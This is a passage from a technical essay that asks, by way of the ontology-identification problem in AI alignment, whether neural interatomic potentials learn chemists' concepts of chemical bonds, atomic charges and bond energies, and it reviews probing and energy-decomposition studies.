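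Convergence at one scale would help a lot with a diamond maximizer, because carbon atoms and their neighbors all belong to the same scale. But the designers in Arbital's thought experiment had problems when their agent switched from modeling atoms to modeling nuclei. Agreement among chemical models would not show that concepts carry over through that kind of change.

### Quantities that nobody supplied

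The best reply to the view that the concepts are built in is that some of the recovered quantities appear in neither the input nor the training target. The MACE network that Al-Fahdi and colleagues probed had received no charges, oxidation states or bond orders, yet a linear probe could read charges and bond orders from its embeddings. The network links bonded and unbonded neighbors alike, so the links don't show which atoms are bonded.

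However, the input did contain the "never supplied" information in one sense, though not in a form that a linear probe could read. The positions of the nuclei, together with the laws of physics, determine how the electrons spread out, and Hendry describes how the chemist Richard Bader's method recovers the traditional diagram of bonds from that spread. The random-weight control tests how much of the linearly readable form comes from training.

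Shared theory could also produce agreement. The training energies and test charges both come from density functional theory, which approximates the behavior of electrons, so some of the match could reflect the approximation rather than the matter it describes. This seems unlikely to explain most of the match, since the method is fairly accurate for ordinary materials, but comparing against more exact calculations would be a better test.

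Al-Fahdi and colleagues also ran an experiment in the opposite direction, giving calculated charges, bond strengths and bond orders as extra inputs to MEGNet, an older network that receives elements and distances. Its average error in predicting bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression, fell by 15 percent, from 0.095 to 0.081 on a logarithmic scale. When they replaced the extra inputs with zeros or random numbers, the error was 0.097 or 0.098, so the improvement came from the bonding information, not the larger network. The original inputs evidently did not provide that information in a form that MEGNet could use. The researchers did not test a network that also receives the angles between atoms, for which the gain might be smaller.

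### One arrangement of electrons, many bonds and charges

Even if training does produce something like bonds and charges, it remains unclear which definitions of bond and charge they match. Quantum mechanics predicts measurable quantities, such as energies and the density of electrons at each point, but chemical bonds are not among them. To get bonds, a chemist has to assign the electrons to atoms or to the spaces between them, and the theory does not determine how.

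In the standard approximate theories, electrons occupy orbitals, which are functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on spread over space. A chemist can replace the occupied orbitals with mixtures of themselves:

ψ̃ₙ = Σₘ Uₘₙ ψₘ

Here U is a unitary matrix, which acts like a rotation and keeps the new orbitals independent of each other and correctly scaled. The mixing changes no observable quantity.

Beryllium hydride, a straight molecule with the structure H–Be–H, makes a simple example. Its two bonding orbitals both extend over the whole molecule. The values of ψ₁ have the same sign on the left and right sides, while those of ψ₂ have opposite signs. Now mix them:

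ψ_L = (ψ₁ + ψ₂)/√2  and  ψ_R = (ψ₁ − ψ₂)/√2

On the left the two parts of ψ_L add, and on the right they nearly cancel, so ψ_L sits mostly between the beryllium and the left-hand hydrogen. It looks like a textbook bond, and ψ_R looks like the other one. But the electron density depends on the sum of the squares, and

ψ_L² + ψ_R² = ½(ψ₁ + ψ₂)² + ½(ψ₁ − ψ₂)² = ψ₁² + ψ₂²

The two descriptions give the same electron density at every point and the same energy, but one contains two localized bonds and the other contains none. Chemists can likewise describe methane with either four localized carbon–hydrogen orbitals or four orbitals that spread over the molecule.

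Electron density might seem a safer starting point, because mixing the orbitals does not change it and X-ray experiments can measure it. But a chemist who wants the charge on atom A still has to decide which electrons belong to A:

q_A = Z_A − ∫ w_A(r) ρ(r) dr

In this formula, Z_A is the charge of the nucleus, ρ(r) is the electron density at point r, and w_A(r) is the share of that density credited to atom A. The shares at each point add to 1. Hirshfeld's scheme divides the density at each point in proportion to the density each atom would have there if it were isolated. Bader's scheme gives each atom its own region and all the density inside it. The boundaries between regions are surfaces where the density has zero slope in the direction perpendicular to the surface.

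Calculations often build orbitals from mathematical functions centered on the atoms. Mulliken's scheme credits electrons to the atom on which their functions are centered, rather than dividing space between atoms. Where functions on two atoms overlap, it splits the overlap equally between them. The charges can become unstable when a chemist adds very spread-out functions, even if these make the density more accurate.

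Take an invented molecule with two atoms, A and B, each with a nuclear charge of 1. Of its two electrons' worth of density, 0.5 lies close to A, 0.9 lies close to B, and 0.6 lies in between. The schemes might divide the middle part as follows:

| Scheme | Middle density credited to A | Electrons on A | Charge on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshfeld | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Bader | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
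| Mulliken, compact functions | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Mulliken, with spread-out functions added on A | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The charge on A varies by a factor of four, although the molecule is the same. A is positive in all four rows, which fits the idea that the sign of a charge is a more natural concept than its size. For weakly polar bonds, such as those between carbon and hydrogen, even the sign can differ between real schemes.

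More accurate calculations do not remove the choice of how to assign electrons to atoms. Plane waves, which fill a whole crystal, can describe its electrons to any desired accuracy, but they belong to no particular atom. Al-Fahdi and colleagues obtained charges and bond strengths for their probes with a program called LOBSTER, which translates plane-wave results into functions centered on atoms. They acknowledge that any comparison between a network and "bonding" depends on a choice like this one.

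### A crystal in which two kinds of rule fail

The ambiguity has practical consequences in the crystals named after ThCr₂Si₂, a compound of thorium, chromium and silicon. These crystals have the composition AB₂X₂, where B is a transition metal and X is an element such as silicon or phosphorus. The B and X atoms form layers, with positive A ions between them. The crystals combine covalent bonds between B and X, metal–metal bonds between B atoms, ionic attraction between the layers and the A ions, and, in some compounds, X–X bonds that connect one layer to the next.

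Geometric methods decide which atoms are bonded from distances and angles, often using standard atomic radii. In a benchmark that Al-Fahdi and colleagues discuss, all but one of these methods missed the metal–metal bonds in several ThCr₂Si₂-type compounds. A database search for metal–metal bonds that relied on those methods would overlook these crystals.

An alternative uses a calculated bond strength, the integrated crystal orbital Hamilton population (ICOHP), which measures how much the interaction between two atoms contributes to the energy of the electrons. Two atoms count as bonded if their ICOHP is at least 10 percent of the strongest one in the crystal. This rule finds the metal–metal bonds, but it goes wrong with phosphorus in LaRu₂P₂, a compound of lanthanum, ruthenium and phosphorus that is a superconductor at normal pressure. At that pressure, its phosphorus atoms are about 3.0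 ångströms apart across the layers, which is beyond the threshold of about 2.8 ångströms that Roald Hoffmann and Chong Zheng had put on a covalent bond between them. At 2.1 gigapascals the superconductivity disappears, and researchers attribute this to phosphorus atoms bonding to each other.

Al-Fahdi and colleagues simulated the compression and applied both kinds of rule. Under a geometric method called CrystalNN, bonding started close to 2.8 ångströms. Under the energy rule, the phosphorus atoms counted as bonded to each other at every volume, including at normal pressure, where chemists say they aren't.

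One problem is that the energy rule is relative. Suppose the interaction between two phosphorus atoms has a strength of 0.6. The atoms count as bonded if the strongest interaction in the crystal is 5, because 0.6 is 12 percent of that, but not if the strongest is 7, because 0.6 is then less than 9 percent. Representing a property that depends on the strongest bond elsewhere in the crystal would do little to help a network compute each atom's energy from its surroundings.

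Some details still offer support for convergence, though. The full energy curves, without a cutoff, fit Hoffmann and Zheng's account. As the phosphorus atoms approach each other, electron states that weaken their interaction rise in energy and empty out. So the calculation contains the relevant change, but the 10 percent cutoff fails to capture it. The concept of a bond could also help explain why superconductivity disappears, and a learner trained to predict superconductivity might need a variable that changes near 2.8 ångströms, whether or not anyone called it a bond. An interatomic potential has less need for a sharp line between bonded and unbonded atoms, because it predicts energies, which vary continuously as the atoms move.

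### What kind of thing a bond is

Philosophers of chemistry were arguing about what a chemical bond is well before anyone probed a neural network. Chemistry World's *Ionic, covalent, metallic and more* points out that official definitions describe an ionic bond as an attraction, a covalent bond as a region of high electron density and a hydrogen bond as a form of association. No single description covers all three. Hendry's *Two Conceptions of the Chemical Bond* (2008) distinguishes two accounts. On the structural account, bonds are parts of a molecule, located between particular atoms. On the energetic account, there is only bonding, meaning the molecule as a whole has less energy than its separated atoms. The quantum chemist Charles Coulson was more skeptical, and Chemistry World's *A familiar concept that's difficult to define* quotes him calling the bond "a figment of our own imagination".

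Weisberg (2008), in *Challenges to the Structural Conception of Bonding*, tested the structural account in a way that resembles the search for concepts shared between networks. He compared successively better models of the hydrogen molecule and asked which features of the bond they had in common:

| Model of H₂ | Energy to separate the atoms (kJ/mol) | Bond length (picometers) |
|---|---|---|
| Each electron stays with its own nucleus | 24 | 90 |
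| Electrons may swap nuclei (Heitler–London) | 303 | 86.9 |
| Both electrons may also be on one atom | 388 | 74.9 |
| Simple molecular orbitals | 260 | 85 |
| Experiment | 458 | 74.1 |

A 1968 model with 100 adjustable terms came within 0.01 kJ/mol of the measured energy. Weisberg found that the textbook picture, with a shared pair of electrons sitting between the nuclei, fits the crudest model best and fits less well as the predictions improve. In all the models, bonding lowers the energy, and letting the electrons spread out lowers it further. If the same pattern held for neural networks, more accurate ones would predict similar energies but contain less that resembled a localized bond.

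In *A commentary on Weisberg's critique of the 'structural conception' of chemical bonding*, Scerri (2022) disputes the role of delocalization. He argues that the later models do better because extra terms make them more flexible mathematically, and that the terms placing both electrons on one atom describe more localization, not less. This weakens Weisberg's conclusion about delocalization but does not affect his point about energy. Scerri considers the structural and energetic accounts equally viable, with the structural one more useful to chemists and the energetic one more useful to physicists.

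Scerri also offers diamond as a counterexample to the structural account, because its covalent bonding runs in several directions and through the whole crystal. This objection seems hasty. Each carbon atom in diamond has bonds in four definite directions, whereas Hendry, following an argument by the chemist G. N. Lewis, says that an ion in table salt has the same relationship to all its neighbors, so salt has bonding but no individual bonds. Diamond is one of the cases where the structural account works best, and Yudkowsky's definition of diamond depends on that.

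A more pragmatic position is to stop looking for the true definition. Al-Fahdi and colleagues quote the chemist Michael Dewar's remark that usefulness is the only criterion for a model, and they propose judging a measure of bonding by how compactly it summarizes the electrons and how well it predicts properties of interest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of patterns makes this seem less like a concession, because he holds that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than listing every detail. Methane has ten electrons, and a table of their joint wave function with only ten points per coordinate would need 10³⁰ entries. The description "one carbon with single bonds to four hydrogens" leaves out a great deal, but a chemist can use it to predict most of what the molecule will do.

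But there can be many good short descriptions, and which is best depends on what they are for. The pragmatic view therefore supports the existence of useful abstractions more strongly than it supports there being only one natural set of them.

Hendry's later paper probably offers the best answer to both objections. He accepts that structure depends on interests and on scale. A snapshot of ice shorter than one molecular vibration shows disorder, and an average over a longer time shows a regular crystal. A molecule of cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, flips between shapes thousands of times a second while its bonds stay the same. Chemists choose which of these structures to attend to, but in Hendry's words they are "selecting only among the real". On this account, learners with the same task and timescale should tend to converge on the same structure, and learners with different tasks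 may not. Tying a goal to a concept would also be difficult in practice, because several real structures could fit the same word.

### Firm and soft concepts

Chemists have met a version of this problem before. Many nineteenth-century scientists doubted that atoms existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the remaining skeptics changed their minds after Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century, because Perrin's estimate of Avogadro's number (the number of particles in a standard amount of substance) agreed with estimates from several independent methods. The same test can separate firm concepts from soft ones:

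| Concept | Do independent definitions agree? | What a match can show |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Yes, since the number of protons is a whole number | Little in an interatomic potential, which receives it as input |
| Which atoms are bonded in a stable organic molecule | Nearly always | The network sorts neighbors as chemists do |
| Which atoms are bonded in a crystal like LaRu₂P₂ | Often not | Agreement with one particular rule |
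| Bond order | Well for simple molecules, less well elsewhere | The network ranks bonds in roughly the chemists' order |
| Partial charge | More on sign than on size | The embedding contains information about where electrons are |

A high probe score for a soft concept, such as partial charge, can't show which definition the network has found. If two charge schemes correlate at r, a network whose embeddings contained only one of them would still score R² = r² on the other, so a correlation of 0.985 would be enough for a score of 0.97. Al-Fahdi and colleagues' results show some sign of this. The main direction of variation in the MACE embeddings had a correlation of −0.79 with Mulliken charges and the same correlation with charges from the related Löwdin scheme.

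A more revealing experiment would probe the same embeddings for atomic charges from several unrelated schemes. If the probes predicted what the schemes have in common much better than the differences between them, the loosely defined concept of atomic charge would have a well-defined core, and the network would have learned it. If they predicted the differences equally well, the embeddings would contain enough information about the electrons to reconstruct any of the schemes, but would not single out the one a chemist had in mind.

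## Bonds, charges and energies inside interatomic potentials

The probe that read atomic charge from MACE did not show whether training had put that information there or whether the network uses it to compute energy. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give partial answers. Among properties that a probe can read equally well, training adds a lot of information about some and hardly any about others. A network can also predict energies and forces as accurately as competing models while dividing the energy between atoms and bonds in a way that contradicts a standard chemical analysis.

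### Reading bonds from Allegro and MACE

Al-Fahdi and colleagues probed a pretrained Allegro network as well as MACE, using the same 5,978 non-metallic crystals. Allegro has an embedding of 1,024 numbers for every pair of atoms within its cutoff distance, here 6 ångströms, which gave about 5.8 million pairs. They used linear regression to predict each pair's ICOHP (the calculated bond strength from the LaRu₂P₂ example) and a related index of bond order. MACE has embeddings only for atoms, so for MACE they added up the bond strengths and bond orders around each atom and predicted the totals.

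| Network | Quantity predicted by the probe | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro | Bond strength of a pair | 0.99 |
| Allegro | Bond order of a pair | 0.98 |
| MACE | Total bond strength around an atom | 0.95 |
| MACE | Total bond order around an atom | 0.95 |
| MACE | Charge on an atom (Mulliken's scheme) | 0.97 |

These scores are very high, but part of the Allegro result is easy to achieve because only a few of the roughly 54 pairs for each atom can be bonds. As an invented example, suppose one pair in ten is bonded, bonded pairs have an average strength of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and all other pairs have a strength of zero. A predictor that used only whether each pair was bonded would score 0.94. A score of 0.99 would still be a strong result, because the probe would also have to explain about 85 percent of the variation among the bonded pairs.

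Al-Fahdi and colleagues credit these scores to training, but they don't report a control that probes a model with random weights. Their MEGNet experiment used random numbers to replace extra inputs, not trained weights. So we can't tell from the table how much training contributed to the scores.

Their main argument against a purely geometric explanation is a comparison of correlations. Allegro's energy for a pair has a correlation of 0.82 with the pair's bond strength but only 0.64 with its length, although the network receives lengths and never receives bond strengths. This is suggestive, but length alone is a weak rival. An ordinary correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and bond strength falls off along a curve. A second measure in the paper, which also registers curved relationships, gives 0.82 and 0.68. Neither measure takes account of the elements, which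 the network also receives. Crystal chemists have long estimated the strength of a bond from its length and its two elements, using the bond-valence formula:

s = exp((R₀ − d)/b)

Here d is the bond length, R₀ is a tabulated length for that pair of elements, and b is usually about 0.37 ångströms. If this formula, or a probe on an untrained Allegro, came close to 0.99, the input would account for most of the result.

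The main directions of variation in the MACE embeddings provide evidence that does not depend on fitting a probe, because nobody chose them to match a chemical concept. The first direction follows charge and accounts for 24 percent of the variation. The second accounts for 13 percent and has a correlation of 0.72 with the total bond strength around an atom. But oxygen atoms in such crystals are nearly always negative and sodium atoms positive, so a direction that separates elements will tend to correlate with charge, and even an untrained network can separate elements.

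### What training adds

Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, ran the missing control on other networks and other properties. They saved the embeddings that two pretrained interatomic potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, produced for 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. They averaged the embeddings over each crystal and trained probes to predict nine properties. Their main probes combined hundreds of small decision trees, which can pick up curved relationships that a linear regression misses. They then gave both networks random weights and repeated the test at the same layer. For comparison, they also predicted the properties from the chemical formula alone, using 132 statistics about its elements.

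Energy above hull is how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of substances with the same overall composition. The band gap is the energy needed to lift an electron from the filled states to the empty ones, and it is zero in metals. Magnetic-moment density is the net magnetic moment per unit of volume.

| Property | R² from formula alone | R² from trained network (ORB-v3, UMA-S) | Gain over random weights |
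|---|---|---|---|
| Energy above hull | 0.30 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Density | 0.89 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.88 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.03–0.06 |

A probe on an untrained network can therefore predict a crystal's stiffness with an R² of about 0.9. This works because random weights still mix information about each atom's element with information about its neighbors, and stiffness depends mainly on which elements a crystal contains and how tightly they pack. Without the control, a score of 0.95 for bulk modulus would have looked like evidence that the networks had learned to represent stiffness.

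The gain for energy above hull is the largest, but it is weak evidence that networks learn chemistry they were not trained on, because both networks were trained to predict energies and this property is a difference between energies.

Band gap is a better case because it describes electrons, which appear in neither the input nor the training targets. Subtracting the gain puts the untrained networks at about 0.6. The formula alone achieves 0.70, so a fairer estimate of what training adds is about 0.2, which is still substantial. The trained networks' advantage also grows from layer to layer, while the untrained networks' scores stay nearly flat, as one would expect if the trained layers built up the information gradually. Nearly half of the test crystals are metals with a gap of exactly zero, so a probe's score partly reflects how well it separates metals from non-metals. But the scores are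 still 0.86 and 0.88 among the non-metals alone.

Stepurko and Laulainen also checked for less interesting explanations. When they kept related compounds together in either the training or the test set, scores fell by at most 0.04. When they shuffled the labels, the probes did no better than chance.

It is hard to predict how large the gain would be for bond strength or charge. Both depend on the electrons, like the band gap, but they also follow fairly closely from the elements and distances, like density. The two studies' probes also differ. Al-Fahdi and colleagues read bond strength with a linear regression, whereas Stepurko and Laulainen's linear probes did substantially worse than their decision trees on band gap. Comparing scores between the studies would therefore be misleading, and the only good way to measure the gain is to run the bond probe on an untrained Allegro.

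### A probe that relied on the orientation of the crystals

One of the nine properties was the crystal system, which sorts crystals into seven symmetry classes, from triclinic (the least symmetric) to cubic. Stepurko and Laulainen scored these probes with F1 averaged over the classes. Predictions from the formula alone scored 0.52, the ORB-v3 embeddings 0.62 and the complete UMA-S embeddings 0.90.

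An unusual feature of UMA-S embeddings explains much of this. Some of their numbers are components of vectors, or of more complicated objects, that rotate with the crystal. For example, rotating the crystal could change three of the numbers from (3, 4, 0) to (5, 0, 0), while the vector's length stays 5. A crystal's symmetry class does not depend on its orientation, so a probe for crystal system should give the same answer before and after the rotation.

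The researchers randomly rotated each of 1,000 test crystals, recomputed the embeddings and applied the probes they had already trained. The probe on the complete embeddings fell to 0.41, worse than the formula alone, because it had learned to rely on the orientation in which the Materials Project stores its crystals. A probe given only the lengths of the vectors and the scalars, which don't change under rotation, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.81.

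This failure had little to do with training. With random weights, the probe on the complete embeddings scored 0.85 before rotation and 0.32 after it. The untrained network appeared to represent crystal symmetry very well because its input contained an unintended clue.

The crystal-system results also expose a weakness in the random-weight control. At the trained network's best layer, random weights lower F1 by 0.19 to 0.21. But the untrained ORB-v3 scores 0.68 at its own best layer, higher than the trained version's 0.62. ORB-v3 receives the directions of neighboring atoms and its design does not force it to ignore orientation, so the untrained network may be benefiting from the same clue. Stepurko and Laulainen rotated crystals for the untrained UMA-S but not for the untrained ORB-v3, so this explanation is a guess. A control is more convincing when the researcher finds the best layer separately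 for the trained and untrained networks. The choice of layer probably matters less for band gap, where the untrained scores hardly vary between the later layers.

### Why energies and forces do not fix the division of energy

None of these probes shows that a network uses the information they extract, as Stepurko and Laulainen acknowledge. But a network certainly uses the energies it assigns to atoms and pairs, because it adds them up to get its prediction. If these energies matched chemists' bond energies, that would be better evidence than any probe score.

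However, training on total energies and forces does not determine these terms. Suppose a network divides the energy of a molecule among its atoms and pairs of atoms:

E = Σᵢ Eᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Eᵢⱼ

Now choose any smooth function gᵢⱼ of the atoms' positions, with gᵢⱼ = gⱼᵢ. Add it to each pair term, and subtract half of each atom's sum of gᵢⱼ from its atom term:

E′ᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ

E′ᵢ = Eᵢ − ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼ

In the new total, each gᵢⱼ appears once with a plus sign, in the pair term. It also appears twice with a factor of minus one half, once for atom i and once for atom j. These cancel:

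E′ = E + Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢⱼ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ gᵢⱼ = E

Both versions give the same total energy for every arrangement of the atoms. The forces are the same too, because they depend only on how the total energy changes as the atoms move. Training that compares only energies and forces with the reference calculations therefore gives both versions the same loss.

For two atoms bound together by 4 electronvolts (eV), one network might assign 0 to each atom and −4 to the pair. A second might assign +3 to each atom and −10 to the pair. A third might assign −2 to each atom and 0 to the pair, so it would seem to contain no bond at all. All three predict the same energy, and they also predict the same forces if their totals stay equal as the atoms move.

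Removing the atom terms leaves only one way to divide the energy between two atoms, but not among three or more, because a network can still raise one pair's energy and lower another's by the same amount. Allegro can do this because its pair terms can depend on the surrounding atoms. More training data of the same kind can't determine the division, so it must come from something else, such as the network's architecture, the labels it receives or the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

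### Pair energies that resemble bond energies

Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025) report an apparent counterexample in *Beyond Scaling*. They trained Allegro on SPICE 2, a large set of molecular calculations, and compared its pair energies with measured bond-dissociation energies, the energies needed to break particular bonds. Although the network received only total energies and forces, its pair energies ranked bonds from hydrogen to carbon, nitrogen and oxygen correctly by strength. They also separated single, double and triple bonds between carbon atoms, with differences close to the measured ones. Within each kind of bond, the pair energies varied by roughly 0.1 to 1 eV, which the researchers attribute to differences in the surroundings.

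A design choice made this result possible. Allegro normally adds a constant to each atom's energy that depends on its element. Hattori and colleagues set those constants to zero and trained the network on the cohesive energy, which is the total energy minus the energies of the isolated atoms. As a result, only the pairs could carry the energy that holds a molecule together:

E_coh = Σᵢ<ⱼ Dᵢⱼ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the energy the network assigns to a pair. (Allegro computes one value with atom i at the center and another with atom j at the center, and Dᵢⱼ is their sum.)

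Methane shows how much this choice narrows the possibilities, and what it leaves open. Separating methane into one carbon and four hydrogen atoms takes about 17 eV. The molecule has four carbon–hydrogen pairs, which must be equal by symmetry, and six hydrogen–hydrogen pairs:

4D_CH + 6D_HH ≈ −17 eV

If the hydrogen–hydrogen pairs are assigned no energy, each carbon–hydrogen pair gets −4.25 eV, close to the roughly 4.5 eV needed to break the first such bond. If each hydrogen–hydrogen pair gets −1 eV instead, each carbon–hydrogen pair gets only −2.75 eV, and the total is the same. A network probably ends up near the first solution because one function has to fit every molecule in the training data, and giving almost no energy to unbonded pairs is a simple way to do that. Since the total energy alone doesn't determine the split, the match suggests that using strong terms for bonded pairs and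 weak ones for the rest is a good compression of molecular energies, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

Two further results from Hattori and colleagues support that view. The pair energies moved closer to the measured values with more training data, although the improvement slowed. And when they trained Allegro only on MatPES, a dataset of mostly inorganic crystals, its pair energies for molecules still followed roughly the same trends. A network that has seen few ordinary molecules should not have learned organic chemists' habits from its data. Both networks had the same architecture, though, and Hattori and colleagues say they don't know whether the findings extend to other designs such as MACE.

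The match was less orderly where bonds were breaking. The researchers plotted each bond's total energy against the difference between its two one-sided values and measured the scatter. With more training data, the scatter shrank for stable molecules, with a sharp change at around 100,000 structures. It shrank much less for carbon–nitrogen and carbon–oxygen bonds in transition states, the arrangements of atoms partway through a reaction. This fits the earlier argument that bond patterns are approximate natural latents because they last, since that argument doesn't apply to bonds that are breaking. The difference could also just reflect a lack of transition states in the training data.

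A related result fits less well with convergence. Adding the inorganic crystals to the molecular data cut the larger network's average error for reaction barriers from 0.58 to 0.44 eV, but its bond energies became slightly more scattered. Hattori and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network had acquired a richer set of representations.

### The same architecture with an atom term

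Kohei Shimamura and Ken-ichi Nomura, who had both worked on that study, later tested what happens when the atoms can carry energy as well. Their paper, *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms* (2026), uses Interacting Quantum Atoms (IQA) as the reference. IQA uses Bader's regions to divide a molecule's energy into an internal energy for each atom and an interaction energy for each pair of atoms. The internal energy is measured relative to that of an isolated atom and is usually positive, because bonding deforms the atom.

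The researchers added an atom term to Allegro and trained it on 1,287 structures of four to nine atoms, taken from chemical reactions. One version learned from total energies and forces alone. Other versions also received the IQA internal energy of each atom as a label. No version received the IQA pair energies. For one molecule, the results were as follows:

| Energy (eV) | IQA reference | Trained without atom labels | Trained with atom labels |
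|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon atom | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Second carbon atom | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen atom | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |
| Carbon–carbon pair | −6.6 | −0.4 | about −6.6 |
| One carbon–nitrogen pair | −13.8 | −0.5 | −12.6 |
| Another carbon–nitrogen pair | −19.4 | −0.6 | −17.2 |

Without atom labels, the network gave the energies of all three atoms the wrong sign and assigned very little energy to the pairs. This could not be detected from its accuracy on total energy and forces. On test molecules, its average errors were 0.96 eV for total energy and 0.082 eV per ångström for forces, compared with 0.94 and 0.083 for the standard Allegro design. But its average error for the atoms' internal energies was 12.3 eV.

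The energy error of nearly 1 eV per molecule is large, but the derivation above shows that even a network with no error could settle on a wrong division. Supporters of convergence therefore cannot assume that better training would have produced the right one.

With atom labels, the error for internal energies fell to 0.22 eV, while the errors for total energy and forces stayed about the same. The pair energies then had a correlation of 0.93 with the IQA values, although they had not been trained to match them. Some agreement is expected because fixing the atom terms also fixes the sum of the pair terms. But a molecule of nine atoms has 36 pairs, so fixing the sum still leaves 35 pair energies free. The network's design and training must have favored a division similar to IQA's, which gives some support to the convergence view.

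The 0.93 correlation supports only limited conclusions. The network computes each atom's term from the embeddings of the pairs around it, so the labels shape the same embeddings that produce the pair energies. The average error for pairs was also 2.1 eV. Many of the errors were in the sign, because the network hardly ever gave a pair a positive energy, even where the two atoms repel each other in the reference. Pairs of oxygen atoms had the largest average error, 5.7 eV, almost all of it from predicting attraction where the reference has repulsion. A correlation can be high despite such errors if the energies of the strongly bonded pairs are far enough from the rest.

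After Shimamura and Nomura's network had learned from labels for a few molecules how to divide the energy, ordinary data helped it do so more accurately. They added about 22,700 larger structures with energies and forces but no atom labels. This reduced the error for internal energies on the small molecules from 0.22 to 0.14 eV and slightly improved the pair energies.

Al-Fahdi and colleagues later correctly described Shimamura and Nomura's study as finding a strong correlation between Allegro's pair energies and IQA's, even though the network was not trained on the pair energies. But they do not mention that the network was trained on IQA's atom energies, or that the version without them failed. They present the result as a sign that interatomic potentials learn chemical rules without direct supervision. Shimamura and Nomura call the atom-energy labels "essential" in their abstract.

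### What a partial match is evidence for

The two Allegro studies are compatible because they divided the same energy in different ways. Hattori and colleagues' pair energies resemble the energy needed to break a bond. IQA's carbon–nitrogen pair energy, about 19 eV in magnitude, is far more than it takes to break any such bond, and the positive energies of the deformed atoms offset the large negative pair energies. Both divisions make chemical sense. Allegro arrived at Hattori and colleagues' division when the researchers removed the atom terms, at IQA's when they supplied labels for those terms, and at a third when they did neither.

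Someone who thinks the concepts are built in can therefore argue that bond energies appeared only where people had designed the models to accommodate them. On this reading, the zeroed constants and the atom labels, rather than convergence, explain the bond energies. Similarly, the pattern found by the crystal-system probe came from the researchers' database.

A supporter of natural abstractions has a good answer, which is that the theory never promised agreement on the division of energy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about learners who make the same predictions, and the division makes no difference to any prediction. The energy needed to break a bond is another matter. For methane it is

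E(CH₃) + E(H) − E(CH₄)

This contains only total energies, so gᵢⱼ drops out, and all potentials that are accurate for the molecule and both fragments must give the same value for it. Two networks can thus share the concept "how hard it is to pull these atoms apart" even if no single number inside either of them equals it. The supporter would add that training made a large difference for band gap, which was not part of the design of ORB-v3 or UMA-S.

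The supporter's answer seems right about what the theory predicts, but it gives up something that matters for ontology identification, because a researcher who wants to find "bond" inside a network is looking for a particular quantity. The evidence so far shows that training on energies and forces can produce information about bonding and electrons beyond what is easy to read from the input, but not that the network will store this information in the form chemists use. A match that appears only after researchers supply some labels shows that the chemists' concept is compatible with accurate prediction, not that accurate prediction leads to it.

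Shimamura and Nomura trained their networks from a single random seed, so we can't tell from their study whether a second network without atom labels would divide the energy in the same odd way. It would be fairly easy to train ten such networks from different starting weights, ideally with different designs, and comparing them would help to decide between the two views. If their divisions matched each other but not IQA's, the networks would have converged on a division of energy that people don't use. If every network divided the energy differently, the energy terms inside an interatomic potential would be a poor place to look for a chemical bond.

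## Whether separately trained models represent matter in the same way

Researchers can compare the energy terms of two networks only if both networks have them. Every molecular model has embeddings, so researchers can use those to compare a wider range of models, including chemical and protein language models as well as interatomic potentials. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found agreement between models, but the amount depends heavily on what the studies counted as agreement and which atoms they tested.

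### Neighbors and layout

Researchers compare separately trained models by looking at how each one relates its inputs, such as which molecules lie close together in its embedding. Comparing two embeddings number by number makes little sense because each network has its own coordinates, and one may use 128 numbers for an atom while another uses 256.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, mainly used centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), which Huh and colleagues had proposed for vision and language models. It counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both networks:

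Align(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L))

K̄ᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j in one network, computed as the dot product of their embeddings minus an average. L̄ᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the other network. The factor α(i, j) is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbors of i in both networks, and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Distance correlation uses every pair of inputs, near or far. Let aᵢⱼ be the distance between i and j in one network and bᵢⱼ the distance in the other. Subtracting row and column averages gives centered distances, and the score is their correlation:

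Aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − āᵢ − āⱼ + ā

dCor = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

Here āᵢ is the average distance from i to all inputs, ā is the average over all pairs, and Bᵢⱼ is computed from bᵢⱼ in the same way.

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose two invented networks represent each of six molecules by a single number:

| Molecule | Position in network A | Nearest neighbor in A | Position in network B | Nearest neighbor in B |
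|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | 0 | Ethanol | 0 | Propanol |
| Ethanol | 1 | Methanol | 3 | Propanol |
| Propanol | 3 | Ethanol | 1 | Methanol |
| Methane | 20 | Ethane | 20 | Propane |
| Ethane | 21 | Methane | 23 | Propane |
| Propane | 23 | Ethane | 21 | Methane |

Both networks put the alcohols in one group and the hydrocarbons in another, far away. The distance correlation is 0.99 because the gap between the groups accounts for most of the variation in distances. But no molecule has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, so CKNNA with k = 1 is zero. CKNNA can also be high while the distance correlation is low, if two networks form the same tight groups but arrange the groups differently.

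### Fifty-nine models of matter

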